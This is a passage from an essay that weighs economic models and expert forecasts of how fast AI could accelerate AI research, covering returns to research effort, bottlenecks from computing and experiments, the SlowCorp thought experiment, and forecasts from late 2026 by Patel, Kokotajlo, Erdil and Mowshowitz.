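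Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and only one excludes values below 1. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

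The same series gives infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved one step at a time and hardware can only run so fast. The formula is therefore more useful for judging whether progress would accelerate than how far it would go.

The calculation's λ of 1.40 is also odd. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, which would require them to help one another enough to outweigh any duplicated work. It is more likely that computing grew over the same period and some of its effect was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r too high. Halving both λ and the penalty for harder ideas would leave r unchanged, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster instead of 17.

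They also discuss shortages of computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as a training run, which can last three months or more. Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because AI agents can generate data by trying things and seeing what works.

#### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

In this model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

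Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but overall progress is limited by how fast people do the rest, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks.

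Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited computing could raise research capacity only about sixfold if AI could do half of the work, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. The second figure is much higher than Amdahl's tenfold limit partly because people freed from the automated tasks can all work on the remaining ones. For a millionfold gain, AI would have to do all but about half a per cent of the work. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to fields from cancer treatment to software design, and concludes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

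Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI capability is growing from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete half of the time. Since 2023, that duration has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the research work that it could not do before.

| Kind of progress | Best estimate of returns | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
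|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli explains that the 49 per cent is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs vary over the range of published estimates, not the chance of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, so it can't be used to assess the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

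### A century of progress in under ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more modest claim than Harris, but about technology in general. They expect AI to bring a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. Their argument has three steps:

1. The total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people.
2. This will probably remain true until AI matches people and beyond, so total research effort will then grow far faster than it does now.
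3. Faster growth in research effort will bring faster progress.

If human thinking grows by 4 per cent a year, AI thinking that grows 500 times as fast would increase by 2,000 per cent, or 21-fold, every year. Research effort usually grows by 4 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 55 over a century. Making that century of progress in ten years would take, on average, about 134 times today's effort. If thinking were the only input, AI would reach that level within two years of matching people.

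The third step is the weakest, because it treats thinking as if it were research effort. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and experiments don't increase, AI would need to supply about 18,000 times today's thinking to raise effort 134-fold. At the same growth rate, that would take a little over three years, so the century of progress would still be within reach. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort could never more than double, and ten years would bring only about 15 years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in mathematics and computer science, and slower in drug development and particle physics.

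In the first step, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine growth in computing, better algorithms and improvements after training into a single growth rate. This is also a problem, because better answers and more copies are not interchangeable, for the reason Tadepalli gives about first-year students. The second step requires recent growth to continue for years, and much of that growth depends on ever larger spending on chips.

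A speedup far smaller than a millionfold could still be alarming. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### A company with slow staff

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the problem through a thought experiment. They imagine three AI companies that have the same total amount of computing but very different staff:

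| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year.

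SlowCorp would surely get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's results in a tenth of the time or less. They infer that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least a similar factor, and their best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why slowing staff down would affect progress so much more than speeding them up.

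One explanation is that the inputs are complements. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much hardly improves it. The formula for research effort shows the same asymmetry when the elasticity is low. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, thinking at a fiftieth of the speed cuts effort about 25-fold, while thinking 50 times faster only doubles it. At an elasticity of 1, effort changes about sevenfold in either direction. The intuition behind the thought experiment already depends on the elasticity not being low, so the thought experiment can't replace a measurement of it.

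Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the present balance is not special. The computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and the field has kept advancing. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. An ordinary human company would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who would be wrong to conclude that its speed is useless.

This is a good argument against assuming that returns to speed happen to run out at human speed, but a weaker one against the wheat comparison. Companies choose how many people to hire for the computing they have, so the balance between staff and computing may look unremarkable because they keep adjusting it. Greenblatt and Lifland answer, correctly, that companies can hire more people but can't hire faster ones, so we can't learn much about the value of speed from past hiring.

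Even in their optimistic guess, progress speeds up much less than staff or working time increases. AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff, all of them excellent and each with 50 times as long to work, and it makes progress 20 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland attribute a factor of about three to the larger staff, which leaves about six for speed and quality together. If that factor of six came entirely from speed and the pattern continued, working a million times faster would make progress about 600 times faster.

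### Forecasts from November 2026

Patel, the podcaster who questioned Deutsch about literacy and cats, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

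Patel's (2026) main reason is the progress of AI in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he argues that AI research also has many measures of success that a machine can check for itself, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game. He adds that better data has come mostly from filtering and from generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. This is a reasonable answer to people who say nobody can score AI research, but it doesn't remove the cost of each experiment, which was part of the difficulty in Epoch AI's test.

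Two weeks later, Patel brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz gave another forecast the same month in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 of AI that can fully automate AI research |
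| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to one assumption, the "software-only singularity". This assumes that even with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use them, with each advance helping to produce the next for a long time. Patel's forecast relies on a similar loop. In the models, such a loop requires thinking to substitute well for computing and r to stay above 1. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in either. An estimate he helped produce for chess programs put r at 0.83, though its range also includes values slightly above 1.

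Recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a report in which METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause. But Anthropic's computing was still growing, so the report can't show whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. The same article cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

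Erdil's forecast has also shortened. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the full automation of remote work was about 30 years away.

None of these forecasters expects anything close to a millionfold acceleration. Erdil described the strong version of the loop as perhaps ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
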